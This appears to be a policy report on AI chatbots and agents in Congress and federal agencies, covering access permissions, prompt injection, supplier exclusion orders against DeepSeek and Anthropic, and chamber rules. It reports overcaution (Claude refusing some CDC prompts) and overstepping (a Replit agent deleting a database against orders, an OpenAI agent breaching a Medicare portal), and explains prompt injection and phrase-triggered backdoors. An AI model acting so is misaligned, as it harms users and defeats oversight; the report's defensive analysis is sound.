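Most employees can open far more office files than their work requires, and any assistant that searches those files can bring up ones that colleagues shared carelessly. If a caseworker asked about staffing, an agent might include a colleague's medical leave in its answer. Nobody would have broken a rule, and the system might log only that the caseworker's account had opened a file it was allowed to open.

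One remedy is to label sensitive files and set the assistant to ignore them. According to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the House was still preparing to test Microsoft's labels in mid-2026, although offices had been able to sign up since January for a version of Copilot that can read mail and files. The House was also working to make file sharing easier across the legislative branch, and easier sharing makes accurate permissions more important.

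A stricter remedy is to give the agent its own account, with access only to the passport letters and only until it finishes the task. The logs would then distinguish its actions from the caseworker's. But someone has to set up this access for each kind of job, which uses up some of the time the agent saves.

### Instructions in incoming documents

A language model receives both the user's request and the material it works on as text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from content. Someone who writes to a senator's office could therefore include text that the office's AI agent follows as though a caseworker had written it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate it and advised them to design systems that limit the damage.

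A chatbot that reads a document containing a planted instruction may give a misleading answer, but an agent may act on the instruction. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described the most dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send information out. An agent that answers an office's mail needs all three. The flaw that Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could have let an attacker extract a user's data by sending an email, relied on the same combination.

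Legislatures are particularly exposed to prompt injection because they invite strangers to write to them. The House Chief Administrative Officer counted about 182 million incoming emails in the first half of 2026. The House's filters blocked about 51 million, and staff or software removed another 86,754 malicious messages after delivery. These figures cover all kinds of malicious email and do not measure prompt injection, but hostile messages regularly reach inboxes where an agent could read them. Some of the mail may also come from agents, since POPVOX Foundation reports that lobbyists and advocacy groups already use them to contact Congress.

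### Mistakes that take effect

A chatbot's mistake has no effect until someone uses the answer, so that person has a chance to catch it, though they may not. In summer 2026, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted Claude's answer, including the chatbot's time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. An agent, by contrast, can send the same wrong reply to hundreds of people before anyone checks it.

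Small errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, it will complete a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Real agents often notice and repair their errors, so this estimate is pessimistic, but they can't repair everything. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Lemkin recovered the data, but an office could not as easily recall a confidential letter that an agent had sent by mistake.

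An institution can require a person to approve each action, but someone who faces dozens of requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them. It makes more sense to let the agent search and draft freely, and to require approval before it sends, deletes or pays for anything. The agent could still find files that colleagues had shared too widely.

### Where the Senate and the House draw the line

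The Senate has kept agents away from its data. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* published in full the Senate's March 2026 memo approving the three chat tools. The memo states that Copilot does not search internal drives, shared folders, email or Teams chats on its own. It contains no similar description of Gemini or ChatGPT and does not mention agents. In September, McDaniel reported that Senate offices were still not authorised to use more advanced tools.

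Senate aides cannot use AI agents for official work. The Senate's AI policy is not public, so it is unclear whether the chamber has explicitly prohibited agents or hasn't approved any.

In April 2026, Senate Sergeant at Arms Jennifer Hemingway told an appropriations subcommittee that her office would review AI agents, such as one that books plane tickets, in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026 (Hemingway, 2026, *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*). More than 40 reviews of other AI tools were already under way. Her office also planned to evaluate AI features that suppliers had added to software the Senate already supports. Otherwise, an update could turn an approved program into an agent without review.

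Hemingway also plans to evaluate models that run on site, without a connection to the cloud, and asked for money to hire a data scientist to lead this work. An on-site model would keep prompts away from suppliers, but an agent built on it could still open files that colleagues had shared too widely or follow instructions in a constituent's letter. Cutting the agent off from the internet and outgoing mail would make it much harder to extract data through it, but would also prevent it from doing online tasks such as booking a plane ticket.

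The House allows more than the Senate. FedScoop reported that the House's September 2025 agreement with Microsoft covered a product that includes Outlook and OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. According to The Decoder, the House's technical staff had been testing Copilot since June, before leadership offices and other staff joined the trial. But neither chamber is known to have approved an agent that acts on official data while its user is away.

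### Which institutions have approved agents

In a spring 2026 newsletter, POPVOX Foundation wrote that no parliament had formally approved agents for internal use. This can only refer to autonomous agents, because POPVOX gives Copilot in Word or Outlook as an example of an embedded agent, and the House had already bought Copilot licences.

The word "agent" does not reliably indicate what an institution has approved. In February 2026 the House introduced an IT support tool that its administrators call an "AI-powered agent." It suggests ways to resolve a help request, but support staff decide what to do, so it works more like a chatbot with access to the request.

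The House has since created a place where staff could test more ambitious tools. The Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026) describes a program, announced in July 2026, that invites staff to build their own applications in a sandbox, an environment set apart for experiments. Technical experts from the House AI Center mentor them throughout. Staff had already begun building tools that manage schedules, summarise bills and monitor floor activity. The announcement does not mention agents, so it is not evidence that the House has approved them for everyday work.

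The Pentagon has gone much further. POPVOX Foundation reported that Pentagon staff created more than 103,000 "semi-autonomous" agents in about five weeks from late March 2026. They used Agent Designer, a Gemini tool on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The tool builds an agent from an employee's plain-language description of a job. These agents draft reports on completed operations, analyse images, review strategy documents and process financial data. The department authorised them for unclassified use.

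The count shows how easily staff can create agents, but not how many they still use or how well the agents work. The reported condition limits the information an agent may handle, but not the actions it may take. An agent that processes unclassified financial data could still do damage if it had permission to change the accounts. The Pentagon may have been willing to move sooner partly because it can set access and monitoring rules centrally on its own platform, while in Congress hundreds of independent offices make many of those choices themselves.

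### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data on Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Officials said it had been working on a health research task, Health Tech World reported in *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

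The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it later that month and said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that he called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

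Albanese also described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident had potentially compromised three other government systems. OpenAI's slowness may not have been the only problem. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) described emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

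The government had not deployed this agent, so a ban on agents in every Australian public service office would not have prevented the breach. The case is therefore a stronger reason to secure public websites and make AI companies report incidents promptly than to restrict what civil servants may use.

The case still matters for internal use because an agent with an apparently harmless task obtained files it was not supposed to see. An agent in a ministry could do something similar without breaking into anything, since it would start with an employee's access. An institution that deploys an agent should enforce limits through the permissions it grants rather than rely on the agent to respect limits stated only in its instructions.

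### The cost of the limit

The restrictions hinder Senate aides most on tasks with many small steps. The Republican congressional aide who had Claude build a database of reporters also has it run his office's communications budget, which pays for mail and advertisements to constituents. He told The Washington Post that he hardly has to touch the spreadsheet any more. An aide limited to approved chat tools could get help with a formula or a summary, but would still have to collect the figures and update the file by hand. Senators and their staff also get less experience with the technology they regulate.

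The limit can also lead staff to use personal accounts, which have fewer protections. The aide, who uses a personal Claude account, said he did not know all the rules. An agent in a personal account carries the same risks of error and prompt injection as an approved one, but the institution cannot set its permissions or inspect its logs.

Some agents need no confidential data. Zack Florman, communications director for Representative Laura Friedman, had no coding background when he built a tool called The Capitol Wire in his own time with a personal Gemini subscription. According to POPVOX Foundation, the tool monitors the websites of the House Clerk and the Majority Leader, alerts staff to schedule changes and summarizes bills. Its summaries could be wrong, but it can't leak constituents' letters because it reads only public pages. A ban on all agents would prohibit this tool as well as agents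 that read and answer constituents' mail.

The case for caution is strongest for agents with access to confidential mail, because developers have no complete defence against prompt injection and an office cannot undo a disclosure. Waiting a few months for a review of such an agent is reasonable, even though staff lose time. The same wait is harder to justify for an agent that only reads public websites and cannot send anything without approval. The Senate could clear those agents first while it decides whether any agent should have access to its mail.

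## Orders that exclude a named supplier

A government that distrusts a supplier can issue an order excluding it, whereas an office that distrusts an agent can limit what the agent may open. In 2026 the United States government excluded DeepSeek, whose servers are in China, from its civilian agencies. It also tried to exclude Anthropic, an American company that held a Top Secret facility clearance, from the whole government.

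### The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act

In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, and Congress then banned it by statute. In 2018 Congress passed another ban, on equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of December 2018 created a standing procedure for excluding suppliers, so that Congress would not need to pass a new law for each company.

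The Act set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council. eCFR's *General Regulations* (2021) lists its members, including the White House budget office, the General Services Administration, the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce, and security bodies such as CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. The council looks for "supply chain risk", which the regulations define as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data through it or otherwise manipulate it to spy on or disrupt its use.

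An order takes four steps:

1. The council opens an evaluation on its own initiative, at an agency's request or after a credible tip from anyone, including another company.
2. It considers what data the product can reach, whether it sends data abroad, what influence a foreign government has over the supplier, and whether the supplier or the government could reduce the risk.
3. If the council recommends an order, it must explain why less intrusive measures would not be enough. It notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to object.
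4. Three officials each decide whether to issue an order for their own part of the government.

The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Defense Department and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and the systems that store their most closely guarded information.

An exclusion order stops agencies from buying a product, while a removal order requires them to remove it from their systems. An agency can ask the issuing official for an exception, for example if it cannot do essential work without the product. Officials must review their orders at least once a year.

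Under the regulations, the council must find grounds for an order beyond foreign ownership, such as a foreign law that could force the supplier to hand over data. Outsiders may struggle to check whether it has done so, because the council can keep its recommendations and evidence secret.

### An agency head acting alone

The same Act separately lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own information technology purchases without waiting for the council. Under this power, now in section 4713 of title 41 of the United States Code, the agency head can also tell the agency's contractors not to use the supplier as a subcontractor.

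To exclude a supplier, the agency head first needs a joint recommendation from the agency's senior purchasing and technology officials. The agency must normally notify the supplier and give it 30 days to respond. The agency head must then determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In an urgent case, the agency can exclude the supplier first and notify it later.

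A supplier has 60 days from the notice to challenge either kind of decision in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### What contractors must do

Contractors have to follow these orders too. They may not supply a prohibited product to the government or use one in carrying out the contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. Under the contract clause introduced in December 2023, contractors had to check the government's contracting website for new orders at least every three months, report a prohibited product within three business days of finding it, and impose the same duties on their subcontractors. The purchasing regulations have since been reorganised. The prohibition is now in the same part as the bans on TikTok and some Chinese telecommunications equipment, according to the Department of Education's *ED RFO Deviation Part 40*.

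Suppose a software company sells a benefits agency a program that uses an excluded model to summarise medical evidence. The company has to replace the model, even if the agency never knew which one the program used. The company can normally keep using the model to write advertisements for its private customers, since that work is not part of the federal contract.

For almost seven years, contractors had no published order to check for. In September 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the first, which excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from the intelligence agencies.

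### Bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in the United States in late January 2025. Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) traced the company to High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, and compared officials' concerns to those behind the Huawei rules. Several governments restricted the app within days, mostly by telling their own staff not to use it.

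| Date | Government | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | US House of Representatives | Administrators told offices that DeepSeek was not authorised for official use |
| 31 January 2025 | Texas | No use on state government devices; New York and Virginia followed in February |
| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan | No use in government agencies or critical infrastructure |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia | Removal from national government systems and devices |
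| February 2025 | South Korea | Several ministries, including defence and foreign affairs, blocked access |
| February 2025 | Canada | Restricted on government mobile devices |
| 9 July 2025 | Czechia | No use in the state administration |
| December 2025 | US Congress | Ordered standards for removal from intelligence agencies' national security systems |
| 24 July 2026, public in October | US Department of Homeland Security | Exclusion and removal in civilian agencies |

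Most of these governments objected to the data that DeepSeek collects and to the power of Chinese authorities to obtain it. South Korea acted over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Separately from the ministries' blocks, the country's privacy regulator stopped new downloads by the public that February and allowed them again in April.

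The bans differ in whether they cover a copy of the model that has no contact with China. The Czech ban was based on a warning from the national cybersecurity agency, which exempted DeepSeek's open models if an institution ran them locally without any connection to the company's servers. The American law of December 2025, as reproduced in AGORA's *Prohibition on Use of DeepSeek on Intelligence Community Systems*, requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing any "covered application", including from national security systems that contractors run for the intelligence agencies.

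### The Homeland Security order

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's *Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01* made news in October 2026, but its release date is 24 July. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes much of the text. Mullin issued the order under the 2018 Act after reviewing a recommendation from the council and "affiliated evidence".

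Mullin acted in July, so the order could not have been a response to either of two later events. One was DeepSeek's release of a new model, which came a couple of days before news of the order (Chen, 2026, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*). The other was the security agencies' advisory of 8 September, which accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models on a large scale. Officials may already have held that grievance in July, but the order does not mention it.

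Civilian agencies had to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates at once, including through approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They also had to remove DeepSeek's products immediately or seek an exception. The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations." It does not apply to national security systems, and private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

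Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception from CISA. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. The agencies had presumably received the order by then, but a contractor that first read about it in October may have been too late to ask its agency to apply. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the notice that settles which date the 60 days run from. Homeland Security encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic for unusual activity until they had removed everything.

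News reports disagreed on whether the government had given its reasons. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) told readers that Homeland Security had not specified the threats. In fact, the order contains a summary of risks:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have extensive legal access to private companies' systems.
- Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it track the user's device.
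- Prompts from government employees or contractors could transfer sensitive data to China and produce useful intelligence.
- DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities, according to outside security research.
- The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities.

Homeland Security's footnotes cite public sources, such as DeepSeek's privacy policy and a House committee report. It therefore gave its reasons without disclosing all of its evidence. China's foreign ministry objected that Washington was overstretching the concept of national security.

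### A DeepSeek model on an agency's own server

DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, so an agency can use one without opening an account. If the benefits agency downloads a model and runs it on a server with no outside connection, DeepSeek receives no prompts or account details that the Chinese authorities could demand. The faults in the iPhone app are also irrelevant. Of the five risks on Homeland Security's list, the only one left is that the model may contain malware or vulnerabilities.

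Ordinary malware is the easier threat to check for. Some older file formats for AI models can carry programs that run when a user loads the file, but the format DeepSeek uses for its parameters stores only numbers. The accompanying code is short enough for specialists to read.

The parameters are much harder to inspect. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then, for example, to write insecure code. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that this behavior could survive later safety training. No one has publicly shown that DeepSeek has trained a model this way.

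There is some evidence of a weaker problem. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported tests on a copy of DeepSeek's R1 model. The model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities about 19% of the time when the request contained nothing political, and about 27% when it mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had intended this, and the model may have picked up the association by accident during training on politically censored material. Either way, an agency would receive worse code, even if it ran the model on a disconnected server.

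DeepSeek's models have also been easier to manipulate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. This is a good reason not to let such an agent read constituents' mail. The finding applies to a 2025 model, and newer ones need their own tests.

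A broad order is also easier to enforce. An administrator can block DeepSeek's website but may not know that a contractor's program uses a DeepSeek model. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies these third-party products as a major tracking problem. If a rule allowed isolated copies, someone would have to check every product for hidden connections, whereas a complete ban only requires suppliers to disclose whether DeepSeek is present.

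Even that may be difficult, because "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is vague. The phrase seems to cover the version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity released in February 2025 after retraining it to remove Chinese censorship. DeepSeek has also used R1's output to train smaller models based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and other developers may have done the same without saying so. If a programmer once asked DeepSeek to fix a few lines of code, a literal reader might count the finished program too. Contractors need Homeland Security to specify how indirect a use of DeepSeek still counts.

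The data-transfer reason therefore justifies banning DeepSeek's app, its website and any product that sends prompts to its servers, but not an isolated copy of the model. To ban that, Homeland Security has to rely on the risk of hidden behaviour and the effort of checking for it. These are reasonable grounds for caution with sensitive work, but weaker grounds for refusing to let an agency summarise public documents on a disconnected machine. An agency that wants to do so has to persuade CISA to grant an exception.

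The order also leaves out assistants that other companies host in China, such as Moonshot's Kimi, although they raise much the same concern about data. The Act deals with suppliers one at a time, so the omission may mean only that the council has not finished reviewing them.

### The dispute over lawful uses

None of the objections to DeepSeek's servers applied to Anthropic. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using special models called Claude Gov in March 2025 through other companies' platforms. By then or soon afterwards, Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history,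 along with emails between the two sides.

The Pentagon's terms of use for Claude were looser than the public's. They allowed staff to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow the terms.

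In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's shared platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

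Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. He defended the surveillance restriction by arguing that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. The first objection could weaken as models improve, but the second depends on what Congress does.

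The Pentagon held that elected governments and their appointees decide how to fight wars, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, later defended this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty if the supplier of an essential AI tool keeps control over its lawful uses.

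A buyer has good reason to worry about a supplier's restrictions, because a commander doesn't want to discover during an operation that the lawyers disagree about what counts as autonomous warfare. Such restrictions had already interfered with legitimate work in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

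### The directive and the two designations

At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

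Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some agencies, including the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the same day that companies doing business with the military could not do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have required even a caterer at a military base to cancel its Claude subscription.

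The Pentagon then made two formal designations under separate laws. One used section 3252 of title 10, an older statute that applies only to the military's national security systems. The other used section 4713, which gives agency heads their power under the 2018 Act. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the documents, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?* described many contractors as scrambling to learn whether they could use Anthropic's tools at all. In court, the Justice Department described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had in public. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers accepted that military contractors could use Claude for other customers. Contractors could even use it under a general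 licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under section 4713 to the D.C. Circuit. It challenged the President's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation in a federal district court in California, which temporarily blocked them on 26 March. The government appealed within a week. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

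### The judgment of 27 August

Judge Rita Lin's final judgment in California was almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic, and that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk.

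The court based much of its judgment on how little evidence the government produced. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to support. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude after installation, but it backed away from that claim, and in the end neither side disputed that Anthropic had no such access. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings users cannot inspect.

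Government lawyers were left arguing that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a threat. After the designation, Pentagon officials kept negotiating with the company and told it "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing sensitive work involving Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

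Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled in favor of some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only temporary steps.

### The appeals court's ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the majority relied on a broad reading of the 2018 Act. The decision did not overturn Lin's ruling, because the two courts applied different statutes to different designations.

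| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Heads of the Defense Department and the military services | Head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology generally, including cloud services |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert the system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate the product |
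| Result for Anthropic | District court set the designation aside | Appeals court let the designation stand |

The differences in wording help to explain the results. An American company with a Top Secret clearance is hard to call an adversary just because it insists on two contract terms. Section 4713 does not require the government to show that the company is an adversary, since "any person" can pose a risk.

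The remaining disagreement is about what counts as manipulation. On a broad reading, a supplier that can shape its model's behavior and has strong views on how the military should use it might manipulate the product's "function, use, or operation". The Pentagon does not have to wait for this to happen, because the law concerns the risk of manipulation. Judges also usually defer to the government's predictions about national security.

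On a narrow reading, "otherwise manipulate" covers only acts similar to those listed before it. Sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction all turn a product against its user. A supplier that states its conditions openly and offers to help the customer switch to a competitor does not do this. If refusing a contract term were manipulation, almost any supplier that negotiated firmly could be a supply chain risk.

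The narrow reading seems to fit the Act's purpose better. Congress was thinking of companies like Kaspersky and Huawei, whose customers might not notice an attack, whereas the Pentagon knew exactly what Anthropic would not accept. But Congress used broader language in 2018 than in the older military statute, and a court has to give that choice some effect.

The two sides also disagreed about alternatives to the designation. Section 4713 requires the agency head to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply decline to buy Claude if it disliked the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The administrative law blog Notice & Comment likewise contrasted the designation with winding down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels.

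Even without buying Claude directly, the Pentagon would have received it through defence contractors, which had built it into products they sold to the department. The department could have prevented this by specifying in its contracts which models it would accept. That would have taken more work than a designation, but it would not have labelled the company a security risk.

Law360 expects contractors to become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. A company with one product and one large government customer has a reason to stay quiet if its public criticism can help justify excluding it. Congress and the public may then hear less about the limits of the tools the military is buying.

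Both decisions could be challenged further. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a judgment like Lin's. Anthropic had 45 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. If it did not ask, it has 90 days, until late December 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

### What agencies may use after the rulings

A civilian agency may use Claude under the two rulings. Lin's judgment removed the legal basis for the government-wide ban, and the designation that the Washington court left in place covers only the Pentagon's own purchasing. The agency still has to authorise Claude as it would any other assistant. It can also choose ChatGPT or Gemini instead, and some agency heads may not want to buy from a company that the President has attacked.

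The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its purchases, including products it buys from contractors. A contractor may use Claude for a civilian agency or a private customer while keeping it out of its Pentagon work, which may mean running two sets of tools. Neither designation applied to Congress, so the House could clear Claude for its staff while the executive branch was fighting Anthropic in court.

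An order bars civilian agencies from using DeepSeek without an exception from CISA, and a separate statute bans it at the intelligence agencies. No court has ruled for the company, and the reports of the order include no statement from it.

### Access to data and control over use

The government had a clearer need for an exclusion order against DeepSeek than against Anthropic. An employee can start using a free app without any purchase, and a contractor can build a free model into a product without telling the agency. The government could not prevent either by declining to sign a contract with DeepSeek. Anthropic sold the Pentagon a product under negotiated terms, and the department could end that relationship by ordinary means.

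The two companies also faced different procedures. The council examined DeepSeek and made a recommendation before Mullin signed his order, and the regulations entitled the company to notice and 30 days to reply. In Anthropic's case, the President and Hegseth announced the result before officials wrote down the reasons. Reviewing a company first makes it harder to use a security law to settle an argument, though it does not guarantee a correct decision.

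An agency could prevent DeepSeek's model from sending data to China by running it on an isolated server, without any concession from the company. Further isolation would not have resolved the Pentagon's objection to Claude, which already ran where Anthropic could not access it. Its objection was to the contract. The Pentagon was willing to use the same model on the same servers if Anthropic removed two sentences from its terms of use.

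## The rules legislatures set for members and staff

Each chamber of Congress keeps its own list of approved AI tools. House aides may use Claude for official work, even though the Pentagon refuses to buy it, but Senate aides may not.

### The House, from one chatbot to four

In April 2023 the House's chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, handed out 40 licences for ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot, and opened a forum where staff could describe their experiences anonymously. On 26 June she issued rules for all staff. According to the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024), the Committee on House Administration provisionally authorised staff to use ChatGPT Plus only for research and evaluation, only with non-sensitive data and only with its privacy settings switched on. Those settings disabled some features, including the plug-ins that read PDF files,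 so an aide who wanted a summary of a committee report had to paste in the text.

"Research and evaluation" meant that staff could try the chatbot but not rely on it for everyday work. By December 2023, more than 200 staff from over 120 offices had taken part in Szpindor's advisory group, and her office was discussing whether to drop this condition. That month, the Committee on House Administration's *Flash Report* (2023) listed the House's current uses of AI, including letters to constituents, first drafts of talking points and grammar corrections in bills. Staff were clearly already using AI in everyday work while the only authorised chatbot was still on trial. These uses did not necessarily break the rule on ChatGPT, because some of the AI was part of software that offices already had.

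On 29 March 2024 Szpindor told offices that Copilot was "unauthorized for House use". Axios reported that the House's cybersecurity office had found a risk of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". The block covered only the commercial version. By that autumn Szpindor's staff were testing Copilot in Microsoft's commercial cloud, according to an October report by the Committee on House Administration (2024). The test did not contradict the block, because a test by technical staff exposes much less data than everyday use across hundreds of offices. But it does suggest that her office expected to allow some version of Copilot eventually.

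The committee was meanwhile writing rules for AI in general. In March 2024 it held a roundtable with House officers, senior congressional staff and outside experts, including officials from NIST and the Defense Department. In April it published five guardrails, which FedScoop's *Congressional panel outlines five guardrails for AI use in House* listed:

- human control over decisions
- comprehensive, clearly written policies
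- thorough testing of tools
- transparency about the use of AI
- training for staff

The committee kept the guardrails general so that offices could adapt them to their own procedures. The committee itself followed the transparency guardrail, disclosing in a footnote that it had used an AI tool to help make the report clearer and shorter.

The House's full AI policy, HITPOL 8, took effect on 28 August 2024, according to ExecutiveGov (2024), and the committee announced it on 19 September. Under the policy, the House approves each tool only for defined uses. A staff member proposes a use on an internal form, cybersecurity staff review it, and senior staff at the House's AI centre discuss it. The chief administrative officer's office then sends a recommendation to the committee, whose elected members decide what goes on the approved list.

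The one-year Copilot pilot of September 2025 put this policy into practice on a large scale. Each office received licences for some of its staff. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) reported that the House had already reviewed and authorised ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Apple Intelligence and Adobe's cloud software, and was still evaluating the enterprise version of Claude. The Spokesman-Review reported that by March 2026 House aides could also use Claude.

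Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) reported that in April the House allowed Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT Pro and Claude Pro, all with conditions. The last two are consumer plans. Under the guidance in force in August 2026, House staff may not put constituents' information or other sensitive material into a chatbot. By then, about half of the House's Copilot licences were in use and it had extended its Copilot deal.

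### The Senate's two tiers of data

The Senate issued its first rules in December 2023, six months after the House, but allowed three chatbots from the start: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot) and Google's Bard (now Gemini). As in the House, staff could use them for research and evaluation with non-sensitive data.

In October 2025 the Senate adopted a two-tier risk framework. First-tier tools may receive non-sensitive Senate data, and second-tier tools may receive official Senate data. According to FedScoop, the second tier had no AI tools until March 2026, when the Sergeant at Arms' chief information officer cleared Microsoft Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise.

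The memo that 404 Media published offers every Senate employee free access to Copilot Chat and one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. It suggests using Copilot to draft and edit documents, summarise information, prepare briefings and do research. Sergeant at Arms Jennifer Hemingway requested $2.8 million for licences in the 2027 fiscal year.

The memo does not mention Claude or explain why it is missing. Chen (2026) reported in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* that the list still had the same three tools, and no agents, on 23 September. Claude may be among the tools that Hemingway's office is reviewing, but the Senate does not publish its lists.

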